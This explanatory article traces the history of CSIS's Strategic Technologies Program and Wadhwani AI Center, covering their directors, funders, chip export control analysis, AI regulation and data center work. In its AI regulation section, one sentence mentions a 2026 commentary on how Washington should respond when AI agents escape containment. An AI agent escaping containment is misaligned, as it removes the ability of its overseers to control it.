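# The CSIS Strategic Technologies Program and the Wadhwani AI Center

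## The Strategic Technologies Program and its work on AI before 2022

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a private, nonprofit think tank in Washington that publishes research on public policy and brings officials, executives and scholars together to discuss it. Two of its units work on technology policy. The Strategic Technologies Program (the Program), which James Lewis directed from 2002 until January 2025, has dealt mostly with cybersecurity, telecommunications and the rules of the digital economy. The Wadhwani AI Center opened in April 2023 and works on artificial intelligence. Before it opened, AI was one of several topics for the Program's staff, and in March 2018 they proposed a national strategy on what they preferred to call "machine intelligence".

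### CSIS and its programs

Admiral Arleigh Burke and the scholar David Abshire founded CSIS at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became independent in 1987. CSIS now has more than 275 full-time staff and divides its work into four areas: defense and security, geopolitics and foreign policy, economic security and technology, and global development. John Hamre ran it from 2000 to 2026, including all of Lewis's time as a director, and General Joseph Dunford succeeded him.

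CSIS rules out lobbying and promises its scholars independence in its statement of principles, *Ethics & Accountability*. It takes no policy positions as an institution, and its publications carry a note attributing the views in them to the authors alone. Two papers from the same program can therefore disagree about AI, as two from Lewis's program did, without either representing CSIS's view.

Most research at CSIS happens in programs, each with a director, a subject, a few staff, and whatever money the director and CSIS can raise for the work. The staff can be very small. The contact listed on the *Strategic Technologies Program* page, for example, is both a program manager and a research associate. There are also non-resident fellows and advisers, who are affiliated with CSIS and write for it but are not on its full-time staff. Lewis is now one of them. Some programs close, and CSIS keeps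 an archive of these under the heading *Former Programs*.

CSIS's *Our Donors* divides contributions into gifts for particular projects, unrestricted gifts and endowments. In the year to September 30, 2023, according to the audited accounts in CSIS's *Financial Report*, the organization spent $55.9 million and drew down $20.2 million that donors had reserved for named programs and projects. The Asia programs accounted for $5.7 million of that. Lewis's unit drew down $121,958, took in $85,000 of new restricted money and finished the year with $65,522 in hand. These sums would hardly cover the salaries of a director and staff. They exclude unrestricted gifts and federal grants, and other money presumably paid for much of the Program. Still, they suggest how small a technology program's project funding could be, and how much difference one corporate sponsor could make.

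As a safeguard, CSIS publishes a list of donors every year and, according to its *Financial Information*, names the backers of a specific project on the page for the publication or event.

### James Lewis and a program with several names

Lewis came to CSIS from government, where he had worked at the Departments of State and Commerce as a Foreign Service officer and later as a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the federal civil service. According to *Dr. James A. Lewis*, an undated biography held by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, he took part in talks on military bases in Southeast Asia and in the Cambodia peace process, and served as political adviser to U.S. Southern Command. He also led the American delegation to an expert group of the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose member states coordinate their export controls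 (rules restricting sales to other countries) on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses.

Lewis drafted rules on encryption, commercial satellite imaging, radio spectrum and technology exports. His export work covered sales of software and semiconductors to China, according to CSIS's *James Andrew Lewis* page. He also advised four United Nations expert groups on information security, and he has long led an unofficial dialogue with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Chinese think tank. The Program's main subjects under him were cybersecurity, digital regulation and technology competition with China, which follow closely from those jobs.

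His appearances before Congress show the same range. Lewis (2007), in *Addressing the Nation's Cybersecurity Challenges*, told a House subcommittee that cybersecurity seemed intractable and had attracted much exaggeration. Lewis (2011), in *Cybersecurity*, explained to another that the internet was insecure because no one, including its designers, had expected it to become critical infrastructure. Lewis (2019), in *Statement before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, argued that the United States could manage the risk from 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, in part by ensuring that American companies could keep innovating.

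The title page of each statement also names Lewis's unit, and the name changed over time. In April 2007 and May 2011 he was director of the Technology and Public Policy Program. A later biography, the USCC's *Dr. James Lewis* (2014), calls it the Strategic Technologies Program; its file name is dated January 2014. By March 2018 the unit had become the Technology Policy Program, and Lewis still used that name in May 2019 and in 2020. But when CSIS (2023) announced his appointment to an endowed chair, its press release of April 4, 2023 said he had directed the "Strategic Technologies Program" since 2002.

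The program's name therefore changed three times, once between May 2011 and January 2014, once between January 2014 and March 2018, and once between 2020 and April 2023. The exact dates are uncertain, and the accounts for the year to September 2023 still have a line under the old name, "Technology Policy Program". Lewis remained director through all three changes. Matt Pearl succeeded him in January 2025, when CSIS (2025) announced that Lewis would remain as an affiliate.

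### The machine intelligence report of 2018

On March 1, 2018, the Technology Policy Program held an event to launch the report *A National Machine Intelligence Strategy for the United States*. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that sells technology services to the federal government, paid for the project. CSIS's page for the report lists four authors: William Crumpler, with no outside affiliation, and Emma Kinnucan, Josh Elliot and Kirsten Lloyd of Booz Allen.

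William Carter, the Program's deputy director, was probably a fifth author. The report's own page does not name him, but he is listed first among the speakers in CSIS's announcement of the launch (2018), where the hosts call the report "our paper". The other speakers were Kinnucan; Elliot; Ken Anderson, a law professor at American University; and Ned Finkle, vice president for external affairs at the chip company Nvidia. None of the listed speakers came from a government agency.

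In an interview for Defense One's *Needed*, Elliot justified writing a strategy by saying that the existing American framework, which the Obama administration had released in October 2016, had "kind of gone stale". China had since published a national AI strategy, and Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Canada, France and the United Kingdom also had plans.

The report used "machine intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" partly for its tone. Elliot thought "AI" made people think of killer robots, and he described machine intelligence as machines helping humans with a specific task. AIwire's *Report Calls for U.S. AI Strategy Based on Trust* (2018) quotes a broader definition from the report, covering systems that perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", which is roughly the usual definition of AI.

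The recommendations started with research. Companies will pay for work that leads to a product soon, so the authors wanted Washington to pay for long-term, risky research that the private sector had little reason to fund, and to concentrate on national security applications. Elliot suggested a research consortium of government and industry, with the money passing through the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, its technology-scouting office, and, for universities, the National Science Foundation. The report also called for:

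- more computer science education and training in skills such as programming and model development;
- wider release of government data for training models, with privacy protections and standards for data quality;
- federal leadership on standards for safety, ethics and control, and work with companies on ways to test and certify systems.

The authors argued for the last of these on the grounds that, without a framework for governing the technology, the public would come to distrust it. As an example, they cited DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had been censured in Britain the year before for mishandling patient records. They also worried about opaque systems in medical diagnosis and credit scoring, trading algorithms, and automated social media accounts that readers could no longer tell from people. They considered "apocalyptic warnings" from some in the technology industry "overblown",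 and thought part of the government's job was to manage public anxiety.

The authors expected the biggest military change to come in command and control, the directing of forces in battle. An AI system might devise new strategies, anticipate an enemy's tactics and coordinate large numbers of scattered units. They also predicted that, as more decisions happened at machine speed, "human thinkers may be unable to keep up". Elliot was more cautious in the interview and thought that military uses should, for now, be limited to narrow and often tedious analytical work. The standard example at the time was Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to develop software that could sort through drone and surveillance video. Analysts had been watching this video for up to eleven hours at a stretch.

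Booz Allen, as a federal contractor, stands to gain when agencies decide they need more machine learning, so a report calling for a national effort and written mostly by its own staff deserves some suspicion. CSIS disclosed the sponsor on the event page, and the trade press reported it. The content was also fairly conventional. Defense One described several of the proposals as familiar, and officials from DARPA and other agencies were making similar requests for research money, data and trained people in House hearings that spring. The sponsorship probably did more to bring the report about than to shape its content, though the report's light treatment of the larger risks suited the firm's business.

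### Lewis's own view

The 2018 paper predicted that machine intelligence would match or exceed past technological revolutions in breadth and scale, but Lewis, the Program's director, did not expect this. He gave his reasons twice, first in a chapter of *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2018), a white paper by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues for the U.S. military's Joint Staff, published in December 2018. Much of that collection considers whether AI could let authoritarian governments grow rich while keeping tight control of their citizens, and so offer other countries a rival to liberal democracy. Lewis's chapter is a skeptical response to that idea.

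He gave five reasons why China's model would not spread far: China's coercive diplomacy had antagonized other countries; the Communist Party's legitimacy at home was declining; a return to central planning would slow Chinese innovation; it was unclear whether China's military would use AI better than America's; and Chinese-style surveillance depended on institutions of social control that other countries lacked and could not import.

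In the third and most detailed reason, Lewis called it a misunderstanding to say, as many then did, that China's huge population gave its companies more data to train on. Chinese firms were mostly confined to their home market, while Facebook and Google collected data from all over the world. He granted that stricter privacy law in the West could give China an advantage in some kinds of AI. He also saw a plain weakness in China's hardware, because its companies could design specialized AI chips but still relied on foreign suppliers for the most advanced ones, despite massive state investment.

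The chapter ends with the qualification that a large, rich country turns technological leadership into power only if it also has strategic competence. Strategic competence is the only quality named in his final sentence in which he does not credit the United States with superiority.

Lewis devoted a short commentary, *Can Artificial Intelligence Compensate for Strategic Shortcomings?*, published by CSIS in 2020, to this question and answered no. He wrote that the United States had not won a war in more than twenty years and had lacked an effective strategy, for which he blamed civilian leaders, not the military. He argued that AI could not supply a strategy because it could not weigh interests, goals and means against one another. Better weapons could not make up for the lack of one either. In Afghanistan, he argued, vastly superior technology had failed against a primitively equipped opponent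 because the strategy was unworkable.

He compared the claim that AI would "change everything" to earlier claims about cloud computing, blockchain and 5G. In his account, the last technology that had changed everything was the internet, which was already running in the 1980s but took at least a decade after its commercialization in the 1990s to have a substantial effect. He expected AI to follow a similar path. He also cited cyber operations. Military planners had once sprinkled "cyber" over their exercises like "fairy dust", and it took years of planning and practice to make it a useful tool. Companies that simply layered the internet over their old business models had gone bankrupt, and he thought a military would do no better by layering AI over aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft, which he believed were already losing their usefulness.

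Lewis's argument that a new tool gives little advantage until an organization changes how it works does not depend on how good the tool is, so it has dated less than his description of AI. In 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he could fairly call many military applications "at best prototypes" and the technology itself "a vastly improved computing tool". His forecast of slow, incremental effects relied on that description.

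Neither the report nor Lewis's essays came from a unit devoted to AI. The Technology Policy Program, which held the 2018 launch, was run by generalists. *William Carter*, a speaker biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, lists AI among Carter's subjects in this period, along with surveillance and privacy, data localization (rules that keep data inside a country), cyber conflict, bank security, and encryption in police work. Even in April 2023, when CSIS gave Lewis his chair, the press release described his expertise as running from cybersecurity and digital regulation to emerging technologies and social media, without naming AI. By then CSIS had an AI specialist, Gregory Allen, who had arrived in April 2022 to direct a project on AI governance.

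## How the AI work got its own center, 2022 to 2023

On April 14, 2022, CSIS (2022) announced Gregory Allen's arrival as director of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Project and senior fellow in the Strategic Technologies Program. In the press release, Lewis welcomed him, and Allen spoke of joining "as we stand up the new AI Governance Project". Allen's fellowship and Lewis's welcome suggest that the Project sat inside the Program or close to it, but CSIS did not describe the arrangement.

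Allen came from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office then responsible for speeding up the military's use of AI. He had spent three years there, most recently as director of strategy and policy, and before that had worked on market analysis at the space company Blue Origin. In testimony to the USCC, *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), he recalled five trips to China in 2018 and 2019, where he met diplomats, military researchers and executives of AI companies.

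Allen drew on that experience in a commentary of May 20, 2022, *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*. Chinese officials and scholars had publicly called for talks on the risks of military AI. Allen disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked China's military for such talks while he was in office, and that China's military had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. He worried about accidents, such as a faulty early warning system reporting an American attack and prompting a real Chinese strike. The U.S. government had not publicly acknowledged the refusals, so readers had to rely on Allen's word.

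### The October 2022 report

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration announced new controls on sales of AI chips and chipmaking technology to China. CSIS published Allen's analysis, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, within ten days. According to the report, its funding came from Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

Allen started from a criticism that had been circulating since September, when the first part of the policy became public and stopped the American companies Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Chinese chip designers had struggled because customers preferred Nvidia, and without customers they could not afford to catch up. A ban would hand them those customers. Allen thought the reasoning sound, but he argued that the October rules dealt with the problem by closing the routes China might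 take around the first restriction. He described four restrictions that worked together:

1. **Chips.** Sellers needed a license, which officials intended to refuse in most cases, for chips that passed two thresholds. Allen gave these as 300 trillion operations per second and a connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. The second threshold was meant to catch chips for large data centers and spare those in game consoles.
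2. **Design software.** A Chinese company designing its own chips would need specialized software, and three firms with most of their staff in the United States dominated that market. Washington also barred factories anywhere in the world from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers if they used American software or equipment, as all advanced factories did.
3. **Factory equipment.** Chinese factories could no longer buy American equipment for making advanced processors (roughly the 16-nanometer generation or better) or advanced memory chips.
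4. **Components.** If China tried to build the equipment itself, it would have to do so without American parts.

The controls covered commercial buyers as well as the military because, in Allen's account, earlier attempts to separate the two had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, but the university kept building supercomputers with Intel processors it obtained through shell companies. The US government had usually been content to keep China about two generations behind in chipmaking. Allen, who described the new policy as "strangling with an intent to kill", believed the government now wanted to push China's industry below its existing level.

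He supported the policy but found several gaps in it. The rules applied based on a chip's destination, regardless of who owned the buyer, so a Chinese company could still equip a data center in India and perhaps smuggle surplus chips home. The Commerce Department had not yet blacklisted Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips. The controls also needed cooperation from Japan, South Korea and Europe, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency enforcing them, had too little money.

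The report probably received much of its attention because of its timing. Investors had spent a month reacting to the first restriction alone, and Allen explained the whole policy within days of its release. Export Compliance Daily (2022) reported his criticism over Cambricon on October 17. Another CSIS paper, on what the controls meant for American firms and allies, used his list of the policy's four objectives. By late 2023, The Wire China was introducing him as one of Washington's most influential analysts of chip controls on China.

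Allen later lost some of the confidence he had expressed in the report. In *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (spring 2023), he wrote that Nvidia had released versions of its best chips with slower connections, which put them outside the controls. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had estimated that this reduced performance by less than 10 percent. Chinese companies could also buy chips for their foreign subsidiaries and use them from China through the cloud. The first restriction, which the other three were supposed to protect, was therefore the easiest to get around. Allen still thought the administration had broadly judged the semiconductor industry correctly, but he considered the policy weakest at its stated purpose of slowing the Chinese military's adoption of AI.

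The Project followed up on the point about enforcement in December 2022 with *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, which Allen wrote with Emily Benson and William Reinsch of CSIS's Scholl Chair in International Business. They found that analysts at BIS worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that the government databases the analysts depended on crashed routinely. They asked Congress for another $44.6 million a year: $25 million for technology and analysts, $18.4 million for 48 enforcement positions, and $1.2 million for secure offices. They thought each analyst could do five to ten times as much work with machine learning and better data.

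Schmidt Futures also paid for this report, together with Accrete AI, an AI software company. Like Booz Allen in 2018, Accrete was helping to fund a proposal for the government to buy more of the kind of product it sold, and CSIS again disclosed the funding. Under Secretary Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, joined Allen and Reinsch to present the study on December 6. CSIS's announcement of the event, *Improving Export Controls Enforcement Using Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), called the study a joint report of the Scholl Chair and the AI Governance Project. Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say* (2022) identified Allen as the Project's director.

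### The founding gift

On April 3, 2023, CSIS (2023) announced the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, since renamed the Wadhwani AI Center, with Allen as founding director. Romesh Wadhwani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, committed $5 million to fund it.

On its page for that afternoon's *Launch Event* (2023), CSIS instead credited a donation from the Wadhwani Foundation, the charity Wadhwani set up in 2000, and thanked the "Wadhwani Charitable Foundation" for supporting the event. The simplest explanation is that Wadhwani promised the money and one of his foundations was to pay it, though CSIS did not say so. The Wadhwani Foundation's own announcement, *CSIS Launches Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies* (2023), repeats CSIS's wording.

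Neither party gave a payment schedule or any conditions in these announcements. They did not say whether CSIS could spend the whole sum or had to invest it and spend only the income, or whether Wadhwani would have a say in hiring or research. CSIS's general promise of independence for its scholars presumably applied.

The $5 million was a large sum for a technology unit at CSIS. It was about forty times the restricted money that Lewis's program drew down in the year to September 2023, although it may have had to last several years.

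Schmidt Futures supported a particular piece of work, and the October 2022 report names it at the end, so readers can judge whether the sponsor had an interest in the conclusions. Wadhwani's gift instead founded a unit, for which Allen was to "recruit and lead a staff" and develop research that no one had yet specified. Wadhwani's name appears on that research even when other money pays for it. Allen's spring 2023 report on China's chip strategy, for example, gives his title at the Wadhwani Center but credits general CSIS funds and no direct sponsor. Wadhwani was also chairman of SymphonyAI and executive chairman of ConcertAI, both AI companies, so he had a commercial interest in AI policy in general. That interest is harder to weigh against any single paper than Accrete AI's interest in government purchases of software.

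Wadhwani gave his reasons at the launch, according to MeriTalk. He thought regulation had already been falling behind before generative AI, and that China was ahead of the United States in using the technology. He believed Washington needed a think tank that combined AI research with policy recommendations for officials. Allen wanted the government to understand the technology better, encourage its adoption, and protect the country from accidents and misuse.

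CSIS did not mention the Program or the AI Governance Project in the launch release, and the only detail it gave about Allen's earlier time at CSIS was that he had joined in 2022. The next day CSIS named Lewis to the Pritzker Chair in a release that did not mention the new Center. CSIS did not connect the two decisions in either release.

### First staff and launch conference

On May 18, CSIS (2023) named Daniel Roelker the Center's chief technology adviser. Roelker had led more than 350 software engineers at SpaceX and had earlier managed research on cyberwarfare at DARPA. He was still running his own space company, OurSky, so the role was presumably part-time.

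John Costello became deputy director and senior fellow. CSIS (2023) announced his appointment on June 6, four weeks after he appeared under that title at the launch conference. He had been the first chief of staff of the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House, and had earlier worked on intelligence and supply chain security at the Commerce Department. His job was to help Allen coordinate research and events. His time at Commerce suited the Center's work on export controls, though his cybersecurity background would have suited Lewis's program equally well.

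CSIS had also promised a "distinguished Board of Advisors" in April, but it does not appear to have published a list of members.

The Wadhwani Foundation funded the conference, which took place on the afternoon of May 9. According to the agenda for the *Launch Conference* (2023), Hamre and Wadhwani opened it and Alexander Macgillivray, a deputy chief technology officer at the White House, gave the keynote. The conference also included messages from Microsoft president Brad Smith, Accenture chief executive Julie Sweet, and CIA chief technology officer Nand Mulchandani.

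Costello moderated the first panel, on governance and the future of AI. The panelists were Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together; Denise Zheng of Accenture; and William Carter, who led Google's policy work on responsible AI and was probably the Program's former deputy director. Allen moderated the second panel, on AI and warfare, with Margie Palmieri, the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer, and Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command.

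Unlike the Program's 2018 launch, the conference drew officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the CIA. Allen's contacts may have helped, but AI had also become far more prominent since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### What became of the AI Governance Project

The titles of at least two people, Allen and Hiroki Habuka, changed to name the Center instead of the Project. Habuka, a specialist in Japanese technology regulation, was a non-resident fellow with the Project when he wrote *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation* in early 2023. In it, he explained that Japan had no general law restricting AI and relied on voluntary guidance, and he suggested that the G7 countries share reports of AI incidents and work toward accepting one another's certifications. He was a non-resident fellow with the Wadhwani Center by June 6, when CSIS published his follow-up, *The Path to Trustworthy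 AI*, on what the G7 had agreed in May.

In Roelker's announcement, CSIS listed export controls, enforcement technology and the G7's role in AI governance as the Center's recent work. The Center was then six weeks old, but the study of enforcement technology dated from December, when Allen still directed the Project. His April 13 testimony to the USCC also drew on earlier work. He repeated the account of the refused talks and the request for $44.6 million, and extended his analysis of the chip controls. The CSIS copy of the testimony lists five restrictions instead of the earlier four, the last being to stop China from turning to American allies for replacements, but a few lines later it still refers to "these four policies".

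The CSIS AI Council, a group separate from the Project, set out its own recommendations to the G7 in *Advancing Cooperative AI Governance at the 2023 G7 Summit*. Akhil Thadani, who wrote the paper, helped with the research for Allen's spring report and at some point became a research associate at the Center.

CSIS does not appear to have announced the Project's closure or explained why the Center became a separate unit. The Project probably became the Center, given the continuity in people and subjects, but this is an inference from titles and publications. The table lists Allen's titles through the change.

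| Date | Document | Allen's title and unit | Funder named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 14, 2022 | CSIS release on his appointment | Director, AI Governance Project; senior fellow, Strategic Technologies Program | None |
| October 2022 | CSIS report on chip controls | Same two titles | Schmidt Futures |
| December 2022 | CSIS report on enforcement | Same two titles | Schmidt Futures and Accrete AI |
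| April 3, 2023 | CSIS release on the Center | Director, Wadhwani Center | Romesh Wadhwani |
| April 13, 2023 | Allen's testimony | Director, Wadhwani Center | None |
| Spring 2023 | CSIS report on China's chip strategy | Director, Wadhwani Center | General CSIS support |

Allen's link to the Program may have lasted longer than his testimony suggests. The biography for the same hearing, USCC's *Gregory C. Allen* (2023), describes him as both director of the Center and a senior fellow in the Strategic Technologies Program. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce conference biography from that year lists both titles. The two biographies share nearly all their wording, much of it from the 2022 press release, so they probably derive from one text and count as one piece of evidence. Either Allen kept his fellowship for a while after the launch, or someone added his new title as director without removing the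 fellowship.

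## How the two units divide their subjects

CSIS now lists the Program's subjects as cybersecurity, emerging technologies and innovation, digital governance, 5G and other telecommunications, surveillance and privacy, and the role of technology in power and conflict. AI is not on the list, though "emerging technologies" could cover it. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page lists the Center's subjects as AI governance, competition between countries over AI (including export controls on chips), and the use of AI by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

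### A shared department and two new directors

In July 2024 CSIS put Navin Girishankar in charge of a new Economic Security and Technology Department, which includes both units. The department was to unify nearly a dozen CSIS programs, according to India-West's *CSIS Names Navin Girishankar Head Of Economic Security*. Its subjects included AI, semiconductors, quantum technology, cybersecurity, energy and critical minerals, according to New India Abroad's *Navin Girishankar named president of CSIS Economic Security and Technology Department*.

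When the Department published its first report that October, CSIS (2024) presented the new structure as part of a "broader strategic realignment" of its work. The report's recommendations addressed export controls and global technology governance, which the Center already covered. CSIS gave these subjects to the Department as a whole rather than dividing them among its programs. Girishankar now leads more than 50 experts, according to CSIS's *Navin Girishankar* page, and CSIS lists "cross-program collaboration" among the duties of his vice president, Jen Berlin. At least some of the overlap between the two units is therefore intended.

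Both units changed directors in 2025. Matt Pearl, a lawyer, took over the Program from Lewis in January. He had managed wireless policy at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and then directed work on emerging technologies at the National Security Council, where he led the National Spectrum Strategy, on the use of radio frequencies. When CSIS announced his appointment, it listed subjects from cybersecurity and data centers to space commerce, digital assets and quantum computing, but did not mention AI.

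Aalok Mehta became director of the Center in November. He had led policy on responsible AI at Google and overseen domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT. Like Pearl, he had worked at the FCC. CSIS (2025) asked him to cover competition at every level of AI, from data centers to frontier models (the most capable ones) and applications, as well as AI governance and the effects of AI on the economy and workers.

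CSIS did not mention Allen in that announcement. Four weeks later, on December 2, he told a Senate subcommittee that he was the Center's senior adviser. By September 2026 he was running his own research firm, Decision Tree Research. *Mr. Gregory Allen*, his speaker biography for the chip industry conference SEMICON Taiwan, lists no current position at CSIS.

The table compares the subjects CSIS names on the two units' pages and in the announcements of their directors.

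| Subject | Program page | Pearl's appointment | Center page | Mehta's appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Telecommunications | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Quantum computing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Data centers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI governance | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chip export controls | No | No | Yes | No |
| Military use of AI | No | No | Yes | No |
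| AI and the workforce | No | No | No | Yes |

Data centers are the only subject here that CSIS gave to both directors.

### AI regulation

The Program was still publishing on AI regulation after the Center opened. In the second half of 2023 Bill Whyman, a non-resident senior adviser to the Program, wrote a long essay for its blog, CSIS's *AI Regulation is Coming*. He set out ten matters that policymakers would have to address:

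1. overall goals, such as transparency, fairness and security;
2. whether to regulate AI uses in proportion to their risk;
3. ways to reduce risk without full regulation, and harsher rules for malicious users than for companies trying to comply;
4. whether developers need approval before releasing a system;
5. privacy, security and international transfers of data;
6. whether to write new laws or apply existing ones;
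7. whether to create a new agency;
8. the mix of incentives and penalties;
9. whether the rules should extend to suppliers, such as cloud data centers;
10. how to reconcile the rules of different countries.

Whyman did not propose a solution to each problem, but he was clearly wary of requiring advance approval. He contrasted the old telephone network, where companies needed permission to innovate and little innovation followed, with the internet, where anyone could put up a lawful service. He suggested that outside high-risk areas, developers might only need to notify the government before a release. A new agency could bring expertise, but he warned that established companies might capture the agency.

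He predicted that the United States would end up with a "patchwork quilt" of rules because Congress would not pass a broad AI law within the next few years. He expected agencies to use their existing powers in areas such as health care, lending, housing and employment, and presidents to issue executive orders. He saw a real but smaller chance that a large state such as California would pass a major law.

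The forecast about Congress has held up well. In June 2026, two House members were only just releasing a draft federal framework, according to the podcast listings on CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page. But Whyman may have underrated the states. By December 2025, their laws mattered enough that Mehta published a commentary, listed on CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page, against targeting them.

The Center began working on regulation at about the same time as Whyman. Senator Chuck Schumer launched his approach to AI legislation at CSIS in June 2023, and in July the Center published Michael Frank's commentary on managing existential risk from AI without undercutting innovation. Whyman had set aside artificial general intelligence as "more distant and tough to forecast accurately", and focused on issues such as bias, privacy and copyright.

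Since then the Center has published far more on the subject. In October 2025 it published Hiroki Habuka's report on Japanese AI governance and Laura Caroli and Matt Mande's analysis of the United Nations' dialogue on AI. In August and September 2026 Mehta wrote about how Washington should respond when AI agents escape containment and about the AI industry's talk of "pacing the frontier". During the same period, he and Christopher Collins reported on global governance ahead of a U.S.-China summit.

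The Program's later work on AI policy has been less frequent. In July 2025, Pearl, Lewis and Carol Kuntz, a non-resident fellow of the Program, were among twelve CSIS contributors to a commentary, listed on CSIS's *Carol Kuntz* page, on the Trump administration's AI plan. Allen, who still hosted the Center's podcast then, did not contribute. In November 2026, A'ndre Gonawela and Kuhu Badgi wrote for the Program about deepfakes in elections and the slow pace of regulation. Deepfakes are an AI problem, but they also fit the Program's long-standing interest in digital governance.

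### Chips

The Center covers chips largely because of Allen, who became known for the October 2022 report on export controls and kept working on the subject after Mehta replaced him. His December 2025 testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, responded to a common objection to the controls, that they speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

Allen began with solar cells and electric vehicles. The United States had applied no export controls to the equipment for making solar cells, yet China came to dominate that industry. Allen thought that the complexity of a technology was a better guide to China's progress than whether Washington had restricted it. He accepted that the controls had made China want self-sufficiency more, but this did not mean China would achieve it. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory chip company, began replacing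 American suppliers in 2019, before any significant U.S. controls applied to it, with more than 800 people working on the effort full time.

Allen then imagined the United States offering to sell China nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own submarine industry, so the sales would not preserve America's lead. He thought selling China advanced chipmaking equipment would have the same result, and he now considered the controls on that equipment the most important of all. Without that equipment, SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had been stuck for years at the 7-nanometer generation.

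The submarine comparison is less convincing for finished chips. A government can support a shipyard regardless of what it buys abroad, but a chip designer also needs commercial customers, as Allen accepted in 2022. His argument is stronger for factory equipment, which Chinese companies could take apart and copy.

The Center appears to have done less on chips since Allen left. None of the titles on its page from late August to the end of October 2026 mentions them. Mehta has instead written about export controls on AI models. CSIS's 2026 column *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* recommends a piece he wrote with Kevin Kurland and Kate Koren, of the Department's Economics Program, about the administration's controls on Anthropic's most advanced models.

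Meanwhile the Program has begun to cover chips. In mid-2026 its deputy director, Lauryn Williams, explained a shortage of memory chips in CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. AI data centers need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking and connecting ordinary memory chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which control about 95 percent of the world's memory supply, had shifted production toward data centers, leaving less for phones, laptops and cars. New factories were unlikely to bring relief before late 2027. Williams thought the shortage would harm the U.S. economy first, but could also weaken the country in its AI competition with China.

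Williams took up Allen's subject because Apple wanted permission to buy memory from Chinese manufacturers. YMTC, one of the two main Chinese suppliers, was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, and on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. Williams did not endorse Apple's proposal and reported that experts wanted a fuller study of its costs and benefits.

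In September 2025, the Program published a post on CSIS's *Strategic Technologies Blog* by Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin about Chinese lithography (the printing of circuits onto chips). On November 16, 2026, Pearl and Gonawela published a commentary for the Program on a controversy over Nvidia and national security. Four days later, the Program held an event on the memory shortage.

The Program and the Center are not the only parts of the Department that work on chips. Shruti Sharma, of the Renewing American Innovation program, covered the same shortage in CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, and Girishankar hosted a podcast on the U.S.-Japan semiconductor alliance in December 2026.

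### Data centers

The Program took up data centers first. In September 2024, while Lewis was still director, it hosted officials from the Commerce and Energy Departments to discuss growing demand for data centers. In its announcement, *Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security* (2024), CSIS named AI as one cause of that demand. The other speakers came from Microsoft; the data center company Equinix; In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies; and Loudoun County, Virginia.

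Maureen Russell of the Commerce Department and Buddy Rizer of Loudoun County spoke again at the Program's event of June 25, 2026, *Data Centers and the Future of AI Infrastructure* (CSIS, 2026). Whyman was also on the panels, along with a construction executive and representatives of the data center operators CoreWeave and Digital Realty. Amazon, itself a large data center operator, paid for the event. None of the listed speakers opposed new construction, though opposition was one of the main topics. Larkin (2026) reported in *Experts Emphasize Community Involvement in Data Center Decisions*, for the trade publication Broadband Breakfast, that communities had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in 2026. Rizer told the audience that communities must have the right to decide whether a project suits them.

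On October 8, the Center addressed opposition to data centers in an event and podcast episode called "Unpacking the Data Center Backlash", in which Mehta spoke with the writer Jasmine Sun. In August, the Department's energy program had used CSIS's *Energy Shots* (2026) to compare local resistance to data centers with the earlier fight over fracking.

Pearl and Mehta also make much the same case for building. Pearl said in June that the United States could not remain competitive in AI "if we lose this physical infrastructure race". Three weeks earlier, Mehta said at a Department webcast that a lack of computing power would let Chinese companies narrow the gap between their best models and America's (Larkin, 2026, *Experts Discuss Importance of Data Centers to Innovation*). The Program has put more emphasis on security and the practical business of construction.

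### Military AI

The Center's recent military work is mostly about drones. In June 2026 Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande published a brief arguing that software, not drones, would decide the next war. In the autumn Bondar took part in an event on the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone, and wrote with Lilly Min-Chen Lee about what China was learning from the drone war in Ukraine.

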